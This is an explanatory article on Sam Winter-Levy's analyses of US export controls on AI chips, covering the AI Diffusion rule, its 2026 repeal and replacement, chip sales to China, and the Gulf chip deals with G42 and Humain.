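# Sam Winter-Levy on AI chip export controls, the AI Diffusion rule and national power

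## Three strategies for exporting American AI (to December 2024)

Sam Winter-Levy is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where he studies AI and national security. He has worked as an editor at *Foreign Affairs*, reported for *The Economist* and completed a doctorate at Princeton on proxy warfare. Since late 2024 he has written, alone and with colleagues, about which countries should get American AI chips and models, and on what terms.

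The US government can partly decide that question. Companies train and run AI systems in data centers, on thousands of specialised chips that together supply computing power, or compute. American firms design most of the best chips, and sellers need an export license from the US Commerce Department to ship them to many countries. The department can refuse a license or attach conditions to it.

### Why chips, and why the Gulf

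Chips are easier to control than most of what goes into AI because they have to be manufactured and shipped, and few firms can make good ones. By contrast, anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it can do, has the model. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the main suppliers at each step of chip production. Nvidia and AMD design chips, Synopsys and Cadence sell the design software, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the circuits. Almost all the listed firms are in the United States or allied countries.

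In October 2022 the Commerce Department used that concentration against China. It restricted sales to Chinese buyers of the most powerful chips and of the software, machines and components that Chinese firms could have used to make their own. The chip controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with links just slow enough to stay legal. In October 2023 the department dropped the test of link speed, lowered the processing threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 on its own scale, and added a test of processing power per unit of chip area. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of any further redesign: "I'm going to control it the very next day."

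The 2023 update also affected countries that were not its target, because a chip sold legally to a third country can be sent on to China, which officials call diversion. CSIS counts 43 additional countries that came under the restrictions for this reason. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* gives the example of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which belongs to D:4, one of the country groups in which the Commerce Department saw a higher risk of diversion.

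A Chinese company may not need to import chips, because it can use chips in another country through a cloud service, an arrangement known as remote access. The 2023 rules addressed part of this problem by requiring licenses for many foreign shipments to companies headquartered in China. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this was meant to keep such companies from training their models on servers they had set up abroad. The department only asked for public comments on renting time in somebody else's cloud, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A big data center in Abu Dhabi could therefore worry American officials even if no chips left the building. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) has since pointed to Chinese firms that used shell companies to reach American chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia.

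Mohammed Soliman, writing for the think tank Third Way in 2023, warned of the opposite risk, that refusing chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE might give them a reason to move closer to China.

### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft's deal with G42, the UAE's leading AI company, raised both worries. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 wanted Nvidia's chips, but American officials wanted it to remove Chinese technology first.

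G42 made large concessions, at least nominally. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which describes a visit by American researchers in late 2024, reports that G42 sold its stakes in three Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. A G42 representative told the researchers that the company had also scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, some of it from Huawei, but another conceded that much of this equipment had already lost a large part of its value. The stakes had reportedly gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees, and CSIS considered the transfer closer to a reorganization than a divestment.

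The security measures were more concrete. Reed Albergotti (2024) and Kelsey Warner reported for the news site Semafor that G42 barred Chinese nationals from working in its data centers, watched for jumps in computing use that might mean a customer was training a very large model, and hired Pentagon contractors to try to break in.

In return, G42 got chips. Albergotti and Warner wrote in September 2024 that Washington had approved a sale to G42 itself earlier that year, including a sizable order of H100s, then among Nvidia's leading products. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported a separate September license for a facility Microsoft runs in the UAE. Microsoft must keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and nobody may use the chips to train models for people from those countries.

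Under Biden-era licenses, Microsoft obtained far fewer chips than its planned data centers could hold. It later disclosed that those licenses had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, or roughly 7,000 H100s, since the A100 is an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's processing power. According to figures collected by CSIS, the three data centers that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna were building for Microsoft had room for about 80,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents.

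The pace drew complaints from several sides. *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, by Dent and Rumley, recounts that in July 2024 members of two House committees demanded an intelligence briefing on G42's ties to China. Smith said publicly that companies needed "clarity and consistency" from Washington. Emirati officials told the CSIS group that they accepted the reasons for the controls but resented being in the same category as Yemen and Pakistan, "grouped with our crazy neighbors" as one put it. They also said that no one had told them how to get out of it. A G42 executive said the cost of compliance was driving customers to competitors with looser rules. In October Huawei was the top sponsor of Dubai's big technology fair, and a senior Microsoft representative said it was exploiting the American delay "to the extreme". American officials also had reasons to hesitate, including a joint exercise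 that the Emirati and Chinese air forces had held in Xinjiang in July.

### "The AI Export Dilemma"

Winter-Levy wrote about the Gulf twice that year. The first piece, *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, opens at a September 2024 summit in Riyadh, where American and Chinese companies pitched to the same Saudi officials. It describes how the two Gulf monarchies wanted to use AI to turn oil money into a new economy, and what they were spending to do so. Saudi Arabia was planning a $40 billion fund. The essay already mentions that some policymakers in Washington hoped to use computing power to draw both states away from China.

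The second piece, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie paper from December, takes the seller's perspective and also covers India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Türkiye. It draws on dozens of interviews over three months with companies, academics and policymakers in the United States, and with officials and analysts in places including Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. Winter-Levy sorts their views into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. In a later commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), he and his colleague Alasdair Phillips-Robins replaced "diffusion" with "promotion", which is less confusing because the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports. Winter-Levy admits that the groupings are crude. A person can want controls on chips but not on software, and a government can mix all three strategies.

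Supporters of **control** would share the most advanced AI only with a small group of allies: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, probably Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and perhaps some other democracies. They would exclude India, Türkiye and the Gulf states. They would require licenses for chips, large computing clusters and the weights of the best models, and might also limit what Americans can do to help AI projects abroad.

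The case for it is mostly about who physically controls the data centers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read memo of June 2024 that AI could transform science, weapons and economic growth within a few years. If he is right, a data center is a strategic asset, and the host government can gain access to it. Its agents could steal model weights; Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014–2015 even though the company was not based in Saudi Arabia. The government could also seize the data center, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. People who worry about AI safety add that each new country at the frontier is another competitor with a reason to skimp on testing. They and the national security hawks make up most of this camp.

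The club's weakness is that it can shut others out only while nobody else sells comparable chips, a condition Winter-Levy treats as a "contingent feature of the current economic moment". After that, the excluded countries buy from China and resent having been shut out. Some of them, like India and the UAE, were tentatively taking part in American-led work on AI safety and could stop.

**Promotion.** Under this strategy, the government would seek no new powers over models, put few limits on hardware and almost none on software, and help American firms, including the makers of open models, enter as many markets as possible. Chipmakers, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz leaned this way, partly out of self-interest, as Winter-Levy observes. Analysts outside the industry also held this view, including Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center.

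They argue that the first supplier tends to keep the customer, possibly for decades, because switching is expensive once ministries and companies have built their software on one firm's cloud. They also argue that refusing to sell can create foreign competitors. American controls on commercial satellites may have done so in the space industry, and Saudi Arabia, while it faced limits on American chips, put $400 million into the Chinese AI startup Zhipu. Some supporters expect exported models to carry American ideas about speech and privacy.

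The CSIS visitors doubted Microsoft officials' assurance that chip exports would "lock" the UAE into American technology. G42 buys from several chip designers and told the visitors it wants to "abstract the silicon away", so that its own customers neither know nor care whose chips they are using. The visitors thought a full package of chips, cloud and applications might hold a client better. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) later made a similar objection to the White House's export policy, arguing that the idea that hardware sales secure loyalty in software comes from 5G phone networks and fits AI badly. If that is right, promotion takes on the risk of diversion for a smaller benefit than its supporters promise.

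**Leverage.** The remaining camp would sell chips in exchange for concessions as well as money. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI favored a narrow version, in which the concessions concern good AI practice. A country that wants large amounts of compute would have to protect model weights against theft, report AI incidents, make data centers check who their customers are, and perhaps keep a register of its chips. More traditional foreign policy experts would ask for anything useful, such as a break with Huawei, votes at the UN, military basing rights, or an end to support for some militia. This approach appeals because the United States gets a concession for chips it would have sold anyway. G42's decision to discard its Huawei equipment was the working example, and Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration had drifted toward this approach.

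It is also slow, as Microsoft had found, and it can insult people. One industry source told Winter-Levy that country-by-country chip quotas would work as a "trustometer", a public ranking of how far Washington trusts each government.

### What the camps disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will transform military power. Suppose export controls hold a rival back by two years. If the transformation happens within those two years, the controls justify almost any sacrifice. If it takes thirty years, the United States will have annoyed its partners and lost sales for very little benefit.

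The underlying disagreement is about what kind of technology AI is. People who favor control tend to compare it to the atomic bomb, where what counted was having it first, while people who favor promotion compare it to electricity. Winter-Levy cites the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who found that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power in ways that are "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". On this view, the country that works the technology into its factories, offices and army wins, regardless of who invented it. The promotion camp says that when Britain tried to keep its textile machinery at home during the Industrial Revolution, it mainly shrank the market for its own manufacturers.

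Settling one of these disagreements doesn't settle the other, though the pairing of bomb and electricity tends to hide this. Very capable AI could arrive soon and still take decades to spread through an economy. In that case, justifying strict control would require believing not only Aschenbrenner's timetable but also that some early use, such as cyberattack or weapons design, would bring an advantage before AI had spread widely.

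Another question was whether China would backfill, or supply the chips that the United States refused to sell. In 2024 it mostly could not, because its factories made too few working advanced chips even for Chinese demand. Winter-Levy thought China's first opportunity to backfill would be in chips for inference, the running of finished models, which may need fewer top-end chips than training does.

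Later evidence suggests that the American lead over China has shrunk more in models than in chips. In 2026, Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute cited an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that China's lag in models had fallen from about nine months to four or five in little more than a year. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* stated in 2025 that only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale, and Brookings describes Chinese AI labs as short of compute themselves. A government that Washington turned away could therefore get a good Chinese model but might have trouble finding enough chips to run it for a whole country.

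That matters most for leverage, because what Washington can demand in return for chips depends on the buyer's alternatives. It can demand a lot while the alternative is a long wait for an inferior Huawei product, but less as Chinese output grows, even if American chips don't get worse. Supporters of leverage therefore want to bargain now, but bargaining takes a long time.

Officials can also ask for too little in return, giving up a strategic technology for concessions that will look trivial in ten years, or ask for so much that the United States loses a partner and China gains a customer. The G42 deal arguably involved both mistakes. Washington accepted the removal of partly worn-out equipment and a transfer of shares to a sister fund, and it took so long that the delay gave Huawei an argument to use with buyers. Winter-Levy identifies the problem but gives no method for deciding how much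 to ask for.

Winter-Levy also did not pick a strategy. He concluded that "all three strategies have elements to recommend them" and expected versions of each to continue into Donald Trump's second term. He thought a startling new AI capability would help the advocates of control, while the influence of technology companies around Trump would help promotion. He also guessed that Trump, who likes deals and has warm relations with the Gulf's rulers, might not bargain with them especially hard.

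## The AI Diffusion rule and the debate over its replacement (January 2025 to 2026)

On January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office, the Biden administration published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which set terms for selling advanced AI chips to every country. The rule mostly limited how much computing power other countries could buy, although the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised "responsible diffusion".

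Winter-Levy published an analysis the same day, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). He traces the rule to the slow negotiations over Microsoft and G42, which officials could not repeat for the whole world. They wanted to approve trusted companies in bulk and to use American cloud providers as gatekeepers, which would make it harder for China to obtain diverted chips or use chips remotely.

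### How the rule worked

The rule put every country in one of three tiers. Tier one was eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which could continue to buy chips almost freely. Tier three was the arms-embargoed states, such as China and Russia, which could still buy almost none. Tier two was every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf monarchies.

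A tier-two country could import about 50,000 advanced chips in total through 2027, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with Washington. Companies that wanted to exceed this cap had to become validated end users. A tier-two company such as G42 could apply for a national version of this status. It had to make security commitments that American officials could verify and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. Once the company was approved, its imports no longer counted toward its country's cap.

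Companies from tier-one countries could apply for a universal version, which let them build in most of the world without a separate license for each project. In return they accepted limits on where they put their computing power. Take an American cloud company with one million identical chips:

- It must keep at least half, 500,000, in the United States.
- It may place at most a quarter, 250,000, outside tier one.
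- It may place at most 7 percent, 70,000, in any one tier-two country.

The company would therefore need at least four tier-two countries to use its full allowance of 250,000 chips. Still, the status was valuable, because 70,000 chips is more than the ordinary cap for a whole country.

The rule also restricted the export of model weights, but only for closed models above a threshold that no existing model had reached. Companies would have a year before they had to meet security standards for storing such weights abroad. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt, and the threshold would rise as they improved, because restricting a closed model does little good when an equally capable open one is freely available.

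### The reception

Winter-Levy wrote that "much of the rule's conceptual basis is sound," but he was less confident that the government could run it. Years of argument between agencies had left it full of compromises and carve-outs, and slow officials could create a licensing backlog. The rule also made sense only if the United States reformed its permitting and energy policy, because it relied on companies building at home much of what they could not build in tier-two countries.

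Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the AI Diffusion rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales, but Winter-Levy took their strategic argument seriously: if Washington made most of the world wait for chips, those countries would turn to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, later applied the argument about market share to China itself. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that sales there take money from Chinese competitors, pay for American research and keep China's leading AI firms dependent on American technology.

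Biden officials replied that China had no chips to spare. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers outside China with its own advanced chips, and Chinese firms were still stockpiling and smuggling Western ones.

That is a good answer to Oracle as long as Chinese factories cannot meet Chinese demand, but it does not address ITIF's argument, which is about who earns the money inside China. It also leaves out the diplomatic harm. Many NATO members and India were in tier two. Winter-Levy thought the practical effect on most of these countries would be small, since few of them could build a giant data center anyway. But a government may resent its ranking even if it never reaches the cap.

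The rule had supporters in both parties. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised its approach in *The Wall Street Journal*. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to go ahead with it.

### Four ways to replace it

By May 2025 the Trump administration was signaling that it would repeal the rule before most of its requirements began to apply on May 15. A week before that date, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compared four possible next steps for the administration in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

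Under an **American monopoly**, the United States would require licenses for chip exports to every country, including allies, and officials would refuse most of them. The article's first objection is that American companies would struggle to power enough data centers quickly without sites in countries like Australia, Canada and Norway. Cloud companies also need data centers near their foreign customers, partly because some countries require data to stay within their borders.

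The more serious objection is that Japan and the Netherlands, which restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China at Washington's request, could stop doing so if Washington cut them off from chips. A policy intended to keep American chips out of China might then help China make its own.

If the administration repealed the rule without replacing it, it could return to the 2024 controls, which still covered the Gulf and Central Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this was "far from the worst outcome" in the short term. The administration could also drop all restrictions outside the arms-embargoed states. They thought this would be much worse, because smuggling would continue, Washington would lose leverage over the Gulf states, and subsidies and looser regulation would draw data centers abroad.

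**Bilateral deals** would start with a license requirement for everyone and then trade exemptions for concessions. The two authors wanted Washington to make the Gulf states stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors in exchange for chips, but they doubted that the government could negotiate with dozens of countries at once. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) review license applications, and each can object or ask for conditions. Disputes can, in theory, go as far as the president. Without general rules to guide officials, putting thousands of applications through that system would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all". Officials in a hurry might also accept too little in return, for instance by giving up advanced chips for larger purchases of American soybeans.

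They preferred the remaining option, **revised tiers**. General rules would settle routine cases, so negotiators could concentrate on the few swing states where a deal was worth the effort. The objection about overworked officials still applies, because they would have to approve validated end users and negotiate higher caps, but they would have far fewer decisions to make.

They would, however, expand the top tier to include the whole European Union, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland. The rule had not said how a country could move up from the middle tier, and they would tell governments that a good enough offer could move them to the top tier. They would give India a higher cap because, unlike most middle-tier countries, it was likely to reach 50,000 chips soon.

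They would also scrap the 7 percent limit, which they thought added little security on top of the 25 percent limit and the other conditions. This fits badly with their worry about moving a strategic industry to the Gulf, because the cloud company with a million chips could then put all 250,000 of its tier-two chips in Abu Dhabi.

### The shell-company loophole

Their remaining change concerned the Diffusion rule's exemption for small orders, which let each company in a tier-two country receive about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license so that universities and small businesses could avoid the paperwork. Because the limit applied to each company, a smuggler could get around it by registering more companies. Thirty shell companies could obtain about 51,000 H100-equivalents in a year, more than the country's ordinary cap for the whole period to 2027.

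Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed a limit of about 300 chips per company. The same thirty companies would then get 9,000 chips, and a smuggler who wanted 51,000 would need 170 companies, which would be more work and easier to notice.

The improvement would have been temporary, because they also proposed doubling the limit every year for three years, from 300 to 2,400, to allow for better chips. Thirty shell companies could then together obtain 72,000. A lower limit delays the problem, but officials eventually have to find out who owns the companies.

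### A repeal by press release

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced the "rescission" of the Diffusion rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement a year later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that one version of the press release said the department had "announced" a rescission and another said it had "initiated" one. Commerce confirmed that it had only begun the process. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, though officials had orders not to enforce it.

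GAO concluded that this blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce disagreed, arguing that it had only described how it would use its discretion. The refusal confused exporters because parts of the Diffusion rule had put older government guidance into law, and nobody was sure whether those parts still applied.

BIS sent a draft replacement rule for White House review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Reuters saw a document describing the plan, under which countries that wanted 200,000 chips or more might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. This approach is much closer to bilateral deals than to the Diffusion rule's country tiers. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably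 reflected disagreement inside the administration.

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the repeal was announced, as part of a rule on remote access to GPUs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule deleted most of the Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, but kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the controls' worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

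### The November 2026 rule

The new rule is mainly meant to restrict remote access. BIS had held in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

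Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed state. BIS defines "significant" as a total processing performance above 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. The requirement also applies when the owner of chips already abroad starts using them this way. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

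The threshold applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, which appears to leave a problem similar to the one with shell companies. Thirty unconnected data centers, each just below the limit, could together rent out the equivalent of nearly 23,000 H100s. Chinese developers would have trouble training one large model on such scattered chips, but could use them to run models that are already trained.

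The rule also restores license requirements for the country groups that had them before the Diffusion rule, including the Gulf states. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion in those five countries, and exporters must report the shipments.

This is close to what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had predicted. Smuggling through Southeast Asia had followed the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and they expected new controls to push it on to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America, a pattern they called "whack-a-mole". Malaysia and Thailand were already notorious for smuggling when they wrote, so those two countries are weak evidence for the prediction. Brazil is better evidence, although BIS could have identified a risk there without finding much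 smuggling.

Enforcement has also been slow. The Singapore company Megaspeed was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, but Commerce did not put it on a trade blacklist until November 23, 2026, when it also listed six other Southeast Asian entities. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the department had stalled the listing for months.

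The government is again dealing with diversion and remote access, and has responded with another set of country groups. It has no similar response to the other main issue behind the Diffusion rule, which was how much of the world's AI computing power ends up outside the United States and its close allies. The country caps and the requirement to keep half at home are gone, and officials withdrew the one known draft that attached conditions to very large exports. Since nobody enforced the caps, there is no evidence on whether they would have driven buyers to Huawei, as Oracle predicted.

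### Selling to China directly

While officials argued about third countries, the administration loosened the controls on China. It halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the limits for China, in April 2025, then allowed them again in July. The government was then to take 15 percent of the revenue, an arrangement that Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes as unprecedented. Allowing the sales extended the promotion strategy to the main rival of the United States. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Fortune (2025) reported.

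China's internet regulator barred Chinese companies from buying H20s, citing security. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* considers whether China was protecting its own chipmakers or holding out for something better.

In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to China, with the government taking 25 percent. ITIF welcomed the sales but opposed the fee. Pottinger, who had praised the Diffusion rule, told Congress that the chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

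The regulation followed on January 15, 2026. Officials had previously been presumed to refuse licenses for the H200 and weaker chips, but the Federal Register (2026) notice introduced case-by-case review. Independent laboratories in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Sellers must also show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer. The volume of a product that a seller sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

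The United States approved far more H200 chips for export to China than China received. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China was issuing its own import licenses case by case. In August, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

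Bloomberg published *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) on November 18. Two days later, Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) described a congressional committee's report that singled out four Chinese companies, all on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing. The number of chips approved is about eighteen times what the Diffusion rule would have let an ordinary tier-two country import through 2027.

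Winter-Levy does not appear to have taken a public position on the H20 or H200 sales. In May 2025 he and Phillips-Robins called for more action against smuggling to China, which is separate from the sales the government has licensed. Phillips-Robins was the sole author of *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (2025), a commentary on the licensed sales.

The H200 licenses were still in place in early December 2026. Rhodium Group has estimated how keeping or cancelling them could affect the American lead in computing power, comparing all the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies, and the lead falls from a peak of seven to one in 2027 to five to one by 2030, or three to one if China succeeds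 in expanding its own chip production. In the other, Washington cancels the H200 licenses and enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access. The lead in 2027 is then twelve to one instead of six to one, and by 2030 it is seventeen to one if Chinese production disappoints, but only five to one if it goes well. Strict controls would therefore make much less difference by 2030 if China can make enough chips itself.

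## The Gulf chip deals and the case for building among allies (May 2025 to 2026)

While the Commerce Department was withdrawing the Diffusion rule in May 2025, Trump was preparing to visit the Gulf. His administration was considering selling hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, or even millions, to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) urged the administration not to sell them.

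### The case against offshoring

Part of their case concerned China, which is the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner and Saudi Arabia's largest overall. Saudi Arabia is also a dialogue partner of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group that China leads. They found it revealing that Beijing did not protest when G42 broke with Huawei, since it usually objects when foreigners drop Chinese technology. This is weak evidence, because Beijing may have thought the break was cosmetic or may not have wanted a quarrel with the UAE. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also noted that both Gulf governments have spied on American citizens, and that more computing power could improve their surveillance and hacking.

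They did not think the United States needed the deal. Selling more chips to Gulf companies would leave fewer for American AI companies, which were already competing for every chip they could find. Even if Washington let only American companies build in the Gulf, each developer would feel pressure to use cheap Gulf energy and capital because its rivals did. They argued that worries about the United States lacking the electricity for AI were "overblown" because much of the problem was slow permitting. If permitting didn't improve, American companies could build in Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway, which had abundant energy and were more reliable partners.

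They feared a new dependency like the one on Middle Eastern oil, which had led one president after another to cater to the region's rulers. The comparison only partly holds. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out that a country can't capture compute at any single point, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centers. AI chips also last only three to five years, and the best replacements come from American companies. A Gulf government that cut off its American customers would soon need Washington's permission to buy new chips, though it could do a lot of damage before then.

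Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have accepted a smaller bargain. American companies could build some data centers with local partners such as G42, but not their largest or most sophisticated ones. Emirati companies could have enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors, pass their own export control laws, keep American and Chinese technology apart, and let American officials and companies verify who was using the chips and how.

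They thought Washington could insist on this because China had so little to offer instead. That same month, Malaysia announced the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, which involved 3,000 chips.

### What the deals promised and delivered

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt, about the output of a typical nuclear power plant. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating on the campus would get the rest. Saudi Arabia would get about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, starting with 18,000 chips for its new state-backed company, Humain.

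The chips arrived slowly. AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* dates the first reported licenses, which were for American customers in the UAE, to October 2025. According to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026), the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain in November. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000.

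By October 2026, Humain's announced plan with Nvidia covered about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Humain also has AMD chips, which were already serving customers in August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

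G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In December 2025 an Emirati executive promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on December 8, 2026 that the two buildings for this phase were complete. They are 4% of the planned campus, and it is unclear how many chips are running in them. In mid-November, Epoch AI's database of large data centers still listed the site's computing power as zero in its entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

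### Four tests

In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, published on May 16 while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed judging the deals by the number of chips, who receives them, the security conditions and the concessions.

The two authors consider tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. If Saudi or Emirati companies could amass more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years, they would be on track to build frontier-scale data centers. At 2.5 H100s per chip, the ratio the two authors give for Nvidia's GB200, G42's promised 100,000 chips a year would have come to 500,000 H100-equivalents in two years. The 35,000 chips that Commerce approved in November 2025 come to about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

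The deals therefore passed this test at first, mainly because Washington approved so few chips. They may fail it later, since Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach 1 gigawatt and about 2 million H100-equivalents around January 2028.

The two authors preferred that the chips be split among competing companies. If a few companies got large shipments, they wanted those companies to be American subsidiaries or joint ventures with American firms. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI will use them. OpenAI's use of the chips would weaken the complaint that Gulf sales take chips from American developers. But a state-backed Emirati company would still own the hardware, on Emirati soil, which the authors wanted to avoid.

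For security, they wanted regular reports on where the chips were, American permission for any resale, strong cybersecurity, and limits on Chinese customers training advanced models remotely. Washington could best enforce these conditions by threatening to refuse future licenses.

The November 2025 approvals carried security and reporting conditions, but on July 14, 2026, Commerce moved the UAE into the same export category as close allies in Europe and Asia. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which two of the researchers behind Carnegie's data center model helped write, concludes that firms such as G42 can now buy millions of chips without those conditions. Only a "first batch" had reached G42 by then. In *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues describe the change more narrowly, as permission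 for certain companies, including G42.

The November 2026 rule on remote access has since closed part of the gap, because its license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies applies worldwide. But Washington has still given up its easiest way to pressure the UAE, which was to hold up shipments. It could put the country back in its old category, but that would be a much bigger step.

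**Concessions.** Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* describes an Emirati plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and a commitment to finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those the UAE builds at home. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned that headline investment figures often include projects already underway. The data center commitment is easier to check because outsiders can measure the facilities' power capacity.

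Their top priority was ending Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors, and there is no sign that Washington secured this. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in July 2026 and no visible concessions on China or Russia. DW cites an International Institute for Strategic Studies report that the UAE had cut all AI ties with China in 2023, which would have left it less to concede. But Just Security still refers to reported links between G42 and Huawei. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which would make the deal look better on ownership and oversight.

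### Soliman's defense and the Iranian strikes

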